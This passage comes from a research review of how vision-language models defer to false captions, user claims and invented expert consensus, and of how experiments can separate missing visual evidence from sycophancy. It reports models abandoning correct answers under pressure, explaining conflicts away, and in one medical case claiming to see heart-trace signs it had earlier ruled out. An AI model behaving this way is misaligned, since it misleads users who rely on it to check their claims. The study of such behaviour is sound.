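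When the answer changed, Qwen3.5-Plus cited the caption as evidence in all 100 traces, Gemini-3.5-Flash in 99 and Seed 2.1 Pro in 75. When the answer stayed correct, each model cited the caption as evidence in only four or five traces. The models usually still mentioned the caption in these cases, but explicitly rejected it in 70 to 86 of every 100 traces.

In 138 of the 300 traces with changed answers, the model identified a conflict between the caption and something else in the video. In 119 of those, it explained the conflict away. In one video, an alarm screen showed 07:05, but the caption gave the time as 07:04. Qwen3.5-Plus concluded that the alarm had started at 07:04 and was still ringing a minute later. Seed 2.1 Pro first identified a small support wheel on a bicycle, then read a caption saying the bicycle had none and reinterpreted the wheel as a pedal.

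In another case, Gemini-3.5-Flash read the word on a revolving door as "Sandhill", while the caption gave it as "Welcome". The model kept its reading of the door but chose "Welcome" because it misinterpreted the question as being about the caption. Although the researchers had screened the questions for this ambiguity, some of the changed answers may come from misinterpreting the question rather than from trusting the caption.

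The figure of 119 out of 138 covers only answers that changed, so it doesn't show how often models kept the correct answer after noticing a conflict. A rough estimate that includes unchanged answers weights the two groups of traces by how often each outcome occurred and counts every explicit rejection of a caption as a noticed conflict. By this estimate, the answer stayed correct in about 60% of the cases where Qwen3.5-Plus or Seed 2.1 Pro noticed a conflict, and in nearly 90% of those where Gemini-3.5-Flash did.

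All of this describes the reasons the models gave, which may not be what determined their answers. Seed's traces are also only summaries of its reasoning. GPT-5.5 wasn't shown the correct answers, but the traces often indicated which option the model favoured, and this may have influenced GPT-5.5's labels.

### A caption is not a user

The VisualTrust results show that a false statement can change a model's answers even when no one has challenged the model or asked it to agree. They don't show how often the same models would defer to a user, because the caption is part of the picture, has no identified speaker and doesn't respond to anything the model has said. A model could trust captions but keep its answer when a user objects, or do the reverse.

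The caption is part of the image, so it reaches the language model through the vision encoder, like the rest of the scene. A preference for typed text over visual input therefore can't fully explain these results. The models must also be giving weight to the meaning of words in the image.

Some of that weight may be reasonable, since captions on real videos are often informative. A model that is unsure of what it saw should sometimes follow a usually reliable caption, just as it should sometimes follow a usually reliable user. In VisualTrust, however, half of the captions are false and the frames can settle the question, so this policy scores badly. (The researchers also propose a remedy, DEAR, which hides selected content from the model when sources conflict.)

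### Ordinary conversation about a video

Earlier turns of a conversation can affect an answer too, even if the user never disputes anything. Pan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MT-Video-Bench*, assembled 1,000 conversations about videos, most with five to eight turns. They test six abilities:

- working out what a pronoun or indirect description refers to
- recalling earlier parts of the conversation
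- summarising the video and the discussion
- declining to answer when the question is about something that isn't in the video
- following a change of topic
- re-engaging a user who seems uninterested

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest overall score, 77.0%, and most of the open models scored below 60%. Gemini-2.5-Pro also generated the conversations, and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote and applied the grading checklists, which may have favoured the Gemini models. But people reviewed the conversations and checklists, and the automatic grades closely tracked human ones in a sample of 120.

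The fourth ability is the closest to resisting a misleading claim. A user who asks why the person put on a hat, when nobody in the video did, is assuming something false without arguing for it. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 57.7% on these conversations, its lowest among the six abilities, compared with 93.7% on summaries. Most of the open models scored below 45%.

Pan and colleagues also varied the history while keeping the video and questions the same. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B the correct earlier answers, its own earlier answers, or no history, and it did best with the correct answers. They attribute the gap between correct and self-generated history to early errors that carry over into later turns.

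A correct conversation history can help for another reason, though. *MultiVerse* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about images, also gave models the correct earlier answers. The weaker models improved most, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't improve. The paper attributes the gains to the earlier answers acting as examples, from which the models pick up the style and phrasing of the reference answers. A test could rule this out by keeping the style of an earlier answer and changing one fact in it, as VisualTrust does with captions.

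The main MT-Video-Bench scores all come from conversations with correct history, so they probably overstate how well the models would do with their own mistakes in the context. Even with this help, scores fell as conversations got longer. Between five and eight turns, InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 57.2% to 34.6%. The model's own earlier errors can't have caused this drop, but the later questions may have been harder.

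### Rearranging the dialogue

*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of a dialogue a model uses by keeping an image and an instruction fixed and changing the conversation before the instruction. The images show rooms from a robot's point of view. A person talks with the robot in Japanese and then asks for an object, and the model has to draw a box around the right one. Of the 480 instructions, 232 are ambiguous without the conversation. Some of these use a pronoun, and others don't mention the object, which is common in Japanese. The rest describe the object in words that fit more than one thing in the image, such as "the mug" when there are two.

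The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B twelve versions of the input. The table shows ten of them and, for each, the share of boxes that matched the right object (an overlap of at least half the combined area).

| Conversation before the instruction | Ambiguous instructions | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.4% | 87.9% |
| Original, then irrelevant lines | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Original, with an irrelevant line after each turn | 66.4% | 87.9% |
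| Turns in random order | 64.7% | 86.3% |
| Last two turns only | 62.9% | 87.9% |
| Turns in reverse order | 60.8% | 84.3% |
| First two turns only | 48.7% | 87.9% |
| None | 37.9% | 87.5% |
| Unrelated conversation of the same length | 37.9% | 88.3% |
| Neutral acknowledgements of the same length | 36.2% | 88.7% |

The original conversation raised accuracy on ambiguous instructions by more than 30 points, while an unrelated one of the same length made no difference. The benefit therefore came from the conversation's content rather than the extra text. The order of the turns mattered less, since reversing them lowered accuracy by about nine points. Adding irrelevant lines while keeping the useful ones lowered it by only two points (second row), or five instructions out of 232.

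Conversation history helped most when the instruction didn't name the object. It raised accuracy from about 21% to 64% when the instruction used a pronoun, and from about 24% to 85% when the instruction left the object out. When the instruction named an object but the image contained several of that kind, accuracy rose only from about 55% to 62%. A model that ignored all previous text to resist misleading claims would lose these gains.

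The dialogue may also have helped simply by describing the object. In one example, the robot mentions a rectangular black electronic device before the person asks for "the rectangular item". With only the robot's lines, Qwen3-VL-8B was still right 66.4% of the time. The descriptions may have suited this model particularly well, because GPT-5.1 wrote the conversations from captions that Qwen3-VL-8B had produced, though two annotators then corrected them.

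The experiment covers one model and still images, and none of the inserted lines is false. The model coped with irrelevant lines, but it might not cope with a line that gave the wrong colour or location.

### Earlier questions and earlier answers

The conversation history a model needs can also contain an answer that no longer applies. Suppose a user asks which action came first in one clip, then shows a second clip and asks for the same information without repeating the question. The model needs the earlier question but not the earlier answer. Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When History Helps and Hurts*, using clips whose answer depends on either the pictures or the sound. They made two versions of each conversation, so that the first clip's answer matches the second's in one version and differs in the other. The second clip and the final request are the same in both versions.

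In conversations with five clips, median accuracy across 13 models was 79.5% when the two answers matched and 48.5% when they differed, even though nobody had argued with the models. These figures don't estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks during development to be easy when asked directly and to show measurable effects of conversation history.

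Sun and colleagues tested an obvious explanation, that the models stick to their previous answer, by keeping the clips fixed and changing only the text for three models. Replacing the earlier answer with neutral wording gave inconsistent results and lowered accuracy for two of the models. Repeating the earlier question in full corrected between 12.7% and 35.3% of all answers and made at most 1% worse.

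In a separate check, Qwen3-Omni could state the earlier question 96.8% of the time. It answered that question correctly for the new clip 81.8% of the time, and 95.2% of the time when the user repeated the question. So the model usually had access to the question but didn't always apply it to the right clip. An answer that matches an earlier one can look like stubbornness or deference when the model has failed to identify what the user is asking about.

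### Agreement without a challenge

None of these histories contains much about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether text models become more agreeable when their context includes information about the user. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without this chat history in the context.

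The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. Without context, this happened in 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% from Claude Sonnet 4, 41% from GPT 5.1, 61% from Llama 4 Scout and 73% from GPT 4.1 Mini.

The largest increases came from memory profiles, which are short summaries of what a user's conversations reveal about them. With these, the rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For the same three models, the estimated effects of the full conversations were smaller, at 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with the conversations but didn't change significantly with the profiles. GPT 5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either.

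The user never challenges the model in this experiment, so context can raise agreement without an objection. It doesn't follow that the models were trying to please a particular person. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for much of their effect. Unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. (The Llama figures are less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude many contexts in which the model produced nonsense.)

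These are also moral judgements about what a person did, where a reply can be too agreeable without stating anything false. That is harder when the question is about the order of two actions in a clip. Jain and colleagues did not test images or video, but their design would work for both. An experimenter could put a user's real history or memory profile before a question about a clip and count how often the answer changed.

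*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) reports a related experiment with images, which compared five older models with and without the running dialogue in their input. With the dialogue, one measure of hallucination rose by 11.7 percentage points, and the models' answers covered less of what the images showed. The models tended to repeat and extend their own earlier claims instead of describing anything new. The experiment did not measure agreement with the user, but the text that misled the models included their own earlier answers.

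## How can an experiment separate missing evidence from deference to the user?

A model may wrongly agree with a user that the door came before the cup because it never received the frames that show the order. Cao and colleagues call this a failure of availability. If the model has the frames but gives more weight to the user's claim, they call this a failure of weighting.

Missing evidence and deference to the user need different fixes. Better sampling can supply missing frames, but it won't help if the model already has those frames and doesn't use them. Training the model to rely less on users' claims may help when it gives those claims too much weight over the frames. But without the deciding frames, the model has no basis for separating false claims from true ones, so it will also reject true ones.

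To separate missing evidence from deference to the user, an experiment needs a crossed design, which varies both the evidence and the dialogue and tests every combination. Changing only the user's words isn't enough, because the model gets the same frames each time, whether or not they settle the question. Changing only the video, as in REVEAL's blank-video tests, shows whether the frames matter under one prompt, but not whether the model follows the frames over a conflicting claim. In VisualTrust, Zhu and colleagues varied the caption but did not control which frames each model received.

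### Accepting true and false claims

Cao and colleagues measure two acceptance rates:

C = P(the model accepts the claim | the claim is true)

S = P(the model accepts the claim | the claim is false)

J = C − S

S is the usual measure of sycophancy, and C shows whether the model still accepts valid corrections. The difference C − S is Youden's J, called D in the discussion of REVEAL. J is zero for a model that accepts every claim and for one that rejects every claim. When half the claims are true, a model judges a fraction (1 + J)/2 of them correctly, so a J of zero is no better than tossing a coin.

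J must be zero when the deciding frames are missing, and the proof is short. Take a video V in which the cup comes first and a twin V′ in which the door comes first. The twins are otherwise identical, and the actions occupy the same two time slots. Now suppose every sampled frame falls outside those slots. Both videos then give the model the same input *x*, consisting of the same frames, timestamps, question and claim. The claim "the door came first" is false for V and true for V′, so

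S = P(accept | x) and C = P(accept | x)

and therefore J = C − S = 0. The argument assumes nothing about how much the model trusts users. A very deferential model might accept the claim 98% of the time and a sceptical one 10% of the time, but each would do so equally often for both twins.

A J of zero in this condition is therefore useful as a check on the experiment, not as a finding about the model. If J differs from zero by more than chance would explain, something other than the frames must be revealing the order, such as a soundtrack or a difference in timestamps.

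### What a pooled rate hides

Take an invented model that we test on equal numbers of videos with and without the deciding frames:

| | True claims accepted (C) | False claims accepted (S) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding frames present | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
| Deciding frames missing | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| All videos together | 82.5% | 57.5% | 25 points |

A second model might receive the deciding frames every time and still accept 82.5% of true claims and 57.5% of false ones. Its pooled results would match the first model's, even though only the first model sometimes lacks those frames.

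Let *p* be the share of videos whose deciding frames reach the first model. Then

S = 0.45p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 − 0.25p

C = 0.95p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 + 0.25p

J = 0.50p

If a better sampler raises *p* from 50% to 90%, S falls from 57.5% to 47.5% and J rises from 25 to 45 points. The model treats the user as before, even though it seems less sycophantic. It still accepts 45% of false claims when it has the frames, and no sampler can bring S below that. A change in weighting could produce the same ten-point fall in S with *p* still at 50%, if the model accepted 25% of false claims instead of 45% when it has the frames. Only separate figures for the two kinds of video would show which change had happened.

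Something similar happens in text models, where knowledge is missing rather than visual evidence. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, sorted changed answers by whether the model had been right before the user objected. Llama 3.1 8B changed 65% of its answers on one set of questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B changed 52% on another. About 36% of Llama's changes started from a correct answer, compared with 54% of Qwen's. However, the experiment had no neutral second question as a control. Controlling what a model receives separates missing evidence from deference more clearly than inferring what the model knew from one answer.

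### Making the sampler miss the events

Cao and colleagues built 500 test videos for each number of frames. Each video contains two short clips, placed in fixed slots within longer background footage. The clips show unrelated actions, so a model can't use a language prior to guess their order. Swapping the clips produces the video's twin, and the user's claim stays word for word the same.

They control whether the evidence appears in the sampled frames by shifting when the sampler takes them, while keeping the number and spacing of the frames constant. Suppose the actions last from second 16 to 19 and from second 40 to 43, and the sampler takes a frame every eight seconds. If it starts at second 1, it takes frames at seconds 17 and 41 and catches both actions. If it starts at second 5, the frames nearest the actions are at seconds 13, 21, 37 and 45, so it misses both.

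This only works if the actions are short enough to fall between two frames. For an action of length *d* in a video of length *L* with *k* frames, the coverage ratio is

ρ = dk / L

Let ρ be the action's duration divided by the time between sampled frames. A uniform sampler can miss the action only if ρ is below 1. Sampling 16 frames from a 128-second video puts them 8 seconds apart, so a three-second action has a ρ of 0.375. In the main test, the models received 16 frames, 5 to 11 seconds apart, and the actions lasted 1.8 to 4.5 seconds, so every action was short enough to fall between frames.

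The two slots are a whole number of frame intervals apart, so the sampler catches either both actions or neither. In ordinary footage, it can also catch only one. If the sampler started at a random moment and the two actions were at unrelated positions, a ratio of 0.375 would give it both actions 14% of the time, neither 39% and exactly one 47%. The main experiment therefore leaves out the one-action case, which could be the most common.

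### Nine models, with and without the evidence

All the models have about seven or eight billion parameters. The accuracy figures below are converted from the reported scores, and rounding can make J differ from C − S by a point.

| Model | Order correct, no claim | C, both actions sampled | S, both actions sampled | J | C and S, neither sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 76.0% | 77% | 26% | 51 points | 59% |
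| Molmo2 | 82.5% | 99% | 87% | 12 points | 96% |
| InternVL3.5 | 73.0% | 95% | 82% | 12 points | 92% |
| LLaVA-Video | 78.0% | 99% | 95% | 5 points | 98% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.5% | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.0% | 95% | 93% | 2 points | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 97% | 97% | 0 points | 97% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 50.0% | 84% | 84% | 0 points | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO | 50.0% | 88% | 88% | 0 points | 87% |

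The last four models could hardly tell the order even when they received both actions and the user made no claim, so their high acceptance of false claims can't show how they weigh visual evidence against a user. Qwen3-VL's 97% acceptance rate would look like extreme sycophancy in an ordinary test of disagreement. It is unclear why such a recent model does no better than chance here. The researchers scored the probabilities of the option letters instead of a written answer, which may not suit every model.

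The first five models could read the order, and four of them still accepted 82% to 95% of the false claims, so missing frames can't explain their deference. By contrast, seeing the two actions reduced InternVL3's acceptance of false claims from 59% to 26% and raised its acceptance of true ones from 59% to 77%. Its J was almost the same with a claim (51 points) as without one (52), whereas Molmo2's fell from 65 without a claim to 12 with one.

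A control confirmed that the frames showing the actions carry the information. When the researchers replaced those frames with background, all five models fell to chance on the neutral question, which was inevitable because the replacement makes the twins identical. When they instead replaced an equal number of background frames, the models stayed about as accurate as before, which is more informative.

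Adding timestamps helped the models read the order of events but made them only slightly more resistant to the user's claims, if at all. InternVL3.5's accuracy on the neutral question rose from 73% to 86.5%, but its J rose only from 12 to 17 points. Molmo2 also became more accurate, but its J didn't change. These results fit a weighting problem, since the models still deferred to the user even when they understood the video better.

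InternVL3 also distinguished true claims from false ones less well when the user worded them more mildly, with its J falling from 51 to 29 points. The researchers suggest that the model gains more from rejecting a firm claim, but they don't test this.

A model may also be unable to use a frame that was sampled. With 32 frames from a proportionally longer video, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the neutral question fell from 75.5% to 51.5%, even though the frames still showed both actions. Molmo2's accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 80%. Whether evidence is usable therefore depends on the model as well as the sampler, and the simplest way to measure this is to ask a neutral question.

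Cao and colleagues separately tested models that saw only one of the two actions. LLaVA-OneVision got the order right about 75% of the time when it saw the earlier action and 28% when it saw the later one. They attribute this gap to where the visible action falls among the frames. But a model that used position sensibly would do well in both cases. The figures are more consistent with a model that assumes whichever action it sees came first. If such a model saw only the door and the user said the door came first, it could agree without deferring to the user.

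The experiment covers only questions about the order of events, artificial videos and fairly small open models. The user's claim comes with the question, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would abandon an earlier answer. It does show that these models can give the user's claim too much weight even when they demonstrably have the evidence. It doesn't show how often missing frames cause deference in everyday use, because the researchers chose when the sampler would miss the relevant frames.

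### Telling claims apart and leaning towards yes

J has a weakness when a model accepts nearly everything. Molmo2 accepted 96% of claims without seeing either action, so seeing them could raise C by at most four points. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way round this. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the present notation are

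d′ = z(C) − z(S)

c = −½ [z(C) + z(S)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model tells true claims from false ones. The criterion *c* measures its bias toward answering yes or no, and a negative value means it tends to say yes.

For InternVL3, d′ is about 1.4 and *c* is close to zero. For Molmo2, d′ is about 1.2 (it could be from 1.0 to 1.5, because the published rates are rounded) and *c* is about −1.7. InternVL3 looks four times as good as Molmo2 at using the evidence when measured by J, but their d′ values are close, which suggests that most of the difference in J comes from Molmo2's bias towards agreement. The claim still lowered Molmo2's d′, which was about 1.9 on the neutral question, and it roughly halved d′ for the two LLaVA models and InternVL3.5.

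"Weighting" therefore covers at least how much the visual evidence still affects the answer and how readily the model says yes to begin with. A user who relies on the answers mostly cares about J, because a model that agrees with 87% of false claims is a poor check on them. A developer may care more about d′, since a strong tendency to say yes may be easier to correct than lost information. The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, which Cao and colleagues' data don't establish.

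A model's lean towards one answer can badly distort comparisons between models. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) asked five models whether a street photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The ranking by accuracy was the reverse of the ranking by sensitivity, because the models differed so much in their tendency to say yes. In a related task, the user mentioned a nearby place and the model had to name the location. When the image contained no legible clues, the typical answer was as far from the truth as the place the user had mentioned, so the models were in effect repeating the hint. Warning them that the user might be wrong changed their behaviour whether or not the image had legible clues, but helped only when it did, as one would expect if distrust can't replace missing evidence.

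### Real images and blank ones

Another way to remove the evidence is to replace the real image with a blank one. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model defends an answer more firmly when it has received the relevant image. The study used 60 five-option questions with medical images from the Italian state examination for physicians. An unnamed frontier model answered each question with the real image or a white rectangle of the same size, and then faced ten rounds of pressure.

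One form of pressure expressed only doubt ("Are you sure about this answer? Reconsider carefully."). The other invented a consensus among three specialists on a particular wrong option. After the first message, the invented consensus had overturned 94.4% of answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. Doubt alone had overturned 62.5% with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one, so if anything, the model dropped its answers under doubt more often when it had the picture.

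The researchers compared each question with itself, using only questions that the model had answered in both conditions. Their figures imply these counts:

| | Bare doubt | Invented consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Changed with both images | 27 | 51 |
| Changed only with the real image | 8 | 0 |
| Changed only with the blank image | 2 | 2 |
| Changed with neither | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 56 | 54 |

The appropriate test for such pairs, McNemar's test, ignores questions with the same outcome in both conditions. Under bare doubt, that leaves ten questions. If the image made no difference, each would be equally likely to fall on either side, like ten tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two is

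2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 112/1,024 ≈ 0.11

so the apparent advantage of the blank image could easily be chance.

The result for invented consensus is even less informative because the model abandoned 51 of 54 answers with the real image. That left only three questions on which it could have abandoned its answer with the blank image alone. Had it done so on all three, the test would have given a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The pressure was so strong that the experiment could not have detected extra fragility in answers given without an image.

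Felizzi and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the blank image's disadvantage. The one-sided 95% bound was 10.5 points under invented consensus, and under bare doubt the bound excluded any disadvantage. But they hadn't decided beforehand how large a difference would matter. A second model avoids the ceiling, since it changed 34.2% of its answers with the real image and 36.8% with the blank one. That comparison covers only 38 questions, and the interval for the difference runs from 9 points in one direction to 14 in the other.

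Answers also changed without any pressure. The researchers ran the opening question twice under the same settings, once before each form of pressure. The two answers differed on three of 60 questions with the real image and on five with the blank one. These differences are few compared with the total number of reversals, but not compared with the ten that decide the test for bare doubt. Repeating the opening question also doesn't measure the effect of neutrally re-asking it later in the same conversation.

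The most serious limit is that most of the questions could be answered without the image. In earlier runs, the model had answered 38 of the 60 correctly every time, with or without it. The written case description was enough for these, so blanking the image did not remove the deciding evidence. Only four questions consistently needed the image. The model gave up its correct answers to all four at the first challenge, under both forms of pressure, but with so few questions, a standard 95% interval would still include a true rate of giving up correct answers as low as 40%.

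The two conditions also differed in which wrong option the invented specialists supported, with the same option used in only 12 of the 54 pairs. All 110 first-round changes under invented consensus were to the option the specialists had named, so the choice of option clearly affected what the answers changed to. The researchers argue that it didn't affect whether answers changed. That is hard to check because nearly all of them did, and a plausible wrong option might well be more persuasive than an absurd one.

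The transcripts are better evidence of a weighting failure than the percentages. In one case with a real heart trace, the model correctly diagnosed a heart attack affecting the front wall of the heart and ruled out the back wall because certain signs were absent. After the specialists endorsed a back-wall diagnosis, it reported seeing those signs. The model had already read the image correctly, so missing evidence can't explain the reversal.

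When the same question came with a blank image, the model first answered that it could see no trace. After the user expressed doubt once, it described an irregular heartbeat. Two messages later it replied that it might have imagined this, then gave yet another answer. Across all the questions, the model changed its answer an average of 7.4 times over ten rounds of bare doubt, compared with 1.9 times for invented consensus. The model often pointed out that the consensus message was repeated, so the later rounds may partly measure its response to repetition.

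In its first responses to the 60 questions, the model pointed out the missing image 35 times but still answered 29 of those 35 questions. It declined to answer six questions in one run and four in the other, and it abandoned every refusal under pressure.

### Comparing models and comparing answers

Another medical study seems to link good grounding with *more* sycophancy. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) tested six models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,151 questions from three datasets. They estimated each model's tendency to hallucinate by comparing its responses to slightly and heavily blurred versions of the images. They then challenged each model's correct answers by citing a senior radiologist, a panel of radiologists or a medical guideline.

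Qwen3-VL had the best hallucination score on all three datasets but gave up every correct answer. IDEFICS2 had a much worse hallucination score on the main radiology dataset, where it kept about 30% of its correct answers, more than any other model. Over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the hallucination and sycophancy scores was −0.53. Each model appears three times, so these observations are not independent. Averaging each model's results gives a correlation of −0.49, which is not statistically significant with six models.

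Part of the correlation may come from how the scores are calculated. The sycophancy score weights each abandoned answer by the model's initial confidence, and the hallucination score measures uncertainty, so a confident model will tend to do well on hallucination and badly on sycophancy. On the radiology dataset, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 both gave up more than 99% of their correct answers, yet their sycophancy scores were 0.915 and 0.751, nearly the same as their average confidence (0.914 and 0.755). Measuring resistance as the unweighted share of answers kept still gives a weak correlation with hallucination in the same direction (about 0.43). LLaVA-1.5 is an exception to the pattern, with the worst hallucination score and almost no resistance.

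Even a firm correlation wouldn't settle Felizzi and colleagues' question. Aranya and Desai compare different models, whereas Felizzi and colleagues compare the same model's answers to the same question with and without an image. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a well-grounded model keeps 20% of its answers when it has the evidence and 10% when it doesn't, while a poorly grounded model keeps 60% and 50%. The well-grounded model resists less, but evidence makes both models more resistant by ten points. An experiment has to vary the evidence given to the same model to show whether evidence makes it more likely to keep its answer.

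### Crossing two questions with two windows

Removing evidence from a natural video usually changes other things too. A window without the deciding moment may be darker, quieter or nearer the start of the video. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) addresses this by using two questions about the same video whose evidence appears at different times, and two windows that each contain the evidence for only one question. Both questions are asked about each window, so every window is used once with the relevant evidence and once without it.

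Imagine that someone picks up a cup early in a video and opens a blue door later. One question asks what the person picked up, and the other asks for the colour of the door. Invented accuracies might look like this:

| | Cup question | Door question |
|---|---|---|
| Window showing the cup | 90% | 50% |
| Window showing the door | 70% | 70% |

In the window that shows the door, the model answers both questions equally well, as if the evidence made no difference. In the window that shows the cup, the gap is 40 points. Neither comparison is fair, because the cup question is easier. The difference-in-differences removes that advantage:

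(90 − 50) − (70 − 70) = 40 points

To see why, write each accuracy as the sum of an effect of the window (*w*), an effect of the question (*q*) and a gain *e* when the window contains the evidence. The window effect cancels inside each bracket, and the question effect cancels between them:

(q₁ − q₂ + e) − (q₁ − q₂ − e) = 2e

The effect of the evidence is therefore 20 points, as the table shows for each question separately. The cancellation requires the effects to be additive. They can't be near a ceiling, so this method would not have worked for a comparison in which 94% of answers change.

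Ben-Ami and colleagues built 1,208 such sets of two questions and two windows from everyday videos. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 77.9% of questions correctly when the window contained the evidence and 63.9% when it didn't. Much of its accuracy therefore came from context or prior expectations.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether the window contained the evidence for the question. When they changed only the question, the classifier's scores moved in the right direction for 66.1% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The difference-in-differences in predicted probability was 0.429, which means the probability was about 0.21 higher on average when the evidence was present. Brightness, motion and position in the film can't explain this, because they are the same for both questions about a window.

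The classifier also helps separate whether the evidence was available from whether the answer was correct. On 4,800 kitchen clips, when the model's answer was wrong, the classifier still ranked a random clip with the evidence above one without it 72% of the time. A wrong answer is therefore a poor sign that the evidence was missing, even when no user has said anything misleading. The model's own statements were also little help in identifying missing evidence. On one dataset, the model chose the option "there is not enough evidence yet" for 9.7% of inputs without sufficient evidence and 3.8% of inputs with it.

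The labels come from timestamps that mark where the answer appears, but people can sometimes answer sooner. When raters looked at the exact frames the model received, they disagreed with the labels in 24% to 30% of cases. So a researcher who relies on timestamps alone will count some answerable windows as lacking evidence.

Nobody pressured the model in this study, but the same subtraction works for claims. If C₁ and S₁ are the acceptance rates with the deciding frames, and C₀ and S₀ the rates without them, the contribution of the evidence is

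(C₁ − S₁) − (C₀ − S₀)

The second bracket is zero by construction for Cao and colleagues' twins, but it may not be for edited natural videos, whose copies can differ in ways unrelated to the deciding fact. Measuring and subtracting the bracket removes the effect of those differences.

### The conditions a video study needs

For an order question, a minimal design uses two twin videos, two ways of sampling them and three messages: a neutral one, "the cup came first" and "the door came first". When the sampler misses both actions, the model receives the same frames from both twins, so each item has nine distinct inputs instead of twelve.

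| Frames | Message | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions, in either order | Neutral | Whether the model can read the order |
| Both actions, in either order | Each claim | C and S when the evidence is available |
| Neither action | Neutral | Any preference for one order |
| Neither action | Each claim | How readily the model agrees without evidence |

If the experiment tests both claims on both twins, each claim is true once and false once, so a preference for "door" can't be mistaken for deference. If the study tests whether a model abandons an earlier answer, the neutral message should come at the same point in the conversation as the objection. Repeating every condition shows how much the answers vary when nothing else changes.

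An item's question and options must not give away the answer, or removing the frames won't remove the evidence. People should confirm that the sampled frames, not just the full video, are enough to answer the question. If the user supports a wrong answer, it should be the same one with and without the evidence. A realistic study should also include cases in which the sampled frames show only one of the two actions.

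The pressure has to be weak enough that the model keeps some of its answers, and the sample has to be large enough to detect a difference. In the medical experiment, the two image conditions gave different outcomes for 18% of questions when the user only expressed doubt. At that rate, a study would need about 140 paired questions for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, more than twice as many as Felizzi and colleagues had.

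Among video studies, Cao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design. Its main gap is that it presents the claim together with the question. A further experiment could let the model answer first, then send either the claim or a neutral message. This would show whether the deciding frames help the model keep its original answer when it is challenged.

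## Do written reasoning chains show what an answer rests on?

Many newer models write a reasoning chain before their final answer. Suppose the user insists that the answer is the door, and the model writes that, on a second look, the hand reaches the door handle at second three and the cup at second five. This reads like a report of the video, but the model could also be justifying an answer that the user's message had already decided, as Qwen3-VL did when it described a blue sky above an indoor arena.

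Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. With *c* for the chain, *a* for the answer, and *v* and *d* for the video and the dialogue as before,

P(a | v, d) = Σ_c P(c | v, d) · P(a | c, v, d)

The video and the dialogue appear in both factors, so they affect what the model writes in the chain and can still affect the answer once the chain is finished. A user's claim can therefore influence the answer by changing the chain or directly, and someone reading the chain can see at most the first kind of effect. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) also reports only a weak correspondence between correct final answers and chains whose visual statements match the image, so a correct answer is little evidence that the chain describes the image accurately.

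### Five models under five kinds of pressure

*Talked Out of the Truth* measures how pressure affects both the chain and the answer. The questions are about still images: 62 analogue clocks (ClockQA), 150 yes/no questions on pathology images (PathVQA), 150 mathematics problems with figures (MathVision) and 100 questions on photographs that invite racial stereotypes (SB-Bench). For each model, the researchers kept the questions it first answered correctly (between 214 and 308), then asserted a fixed wrong answer, X, in one of five ways.

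In the single-turn setting, the assertion follows the question in the same message, before the model has given any answer. In the two-turn setting, the model answers first and the assertion comes as a reply, with the model's first chain and answer still in the context. The table gives the percentage of answers that moved to the wrong one, with the single-turn rate first.

| Message | GPT-5.4-Mini | Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | Gemini-3-Flash | Mistral-Small-4 | Grok-4.2-Reasoning | Average |
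|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: "The answer is X." | 78.9 / 68.1 | 60.4 / 60.4 | 30.8 / 40.3 | 66.8 / 58.4 | 52.7 / 31.3 | 57.9 / 51.7 |
| Authority: the user claims to be an expert | 51.0 / 47.0 | 52.3 / 42.8 | 17.5 / 26.0 | 65.4 / 57.0 | 39.3 / 1.0 | 45.1 / 34.8 |
| Social: everyone the user asked agrees | 39.0 / 44.2 | 37.5 / 56.1 | 14.6 / 24.4 | 68.7 / 67.3 | 39.0 / 14.5 | 39.8 / 41.3 |
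| Belief: the user believes it is X | 30.3 / 36.7 | 35.8 / 54.7 | 12.3 / 18.5 | 43.9 / 47.7 | 28.7 / 5.4 | 30.2 / 32.6 |
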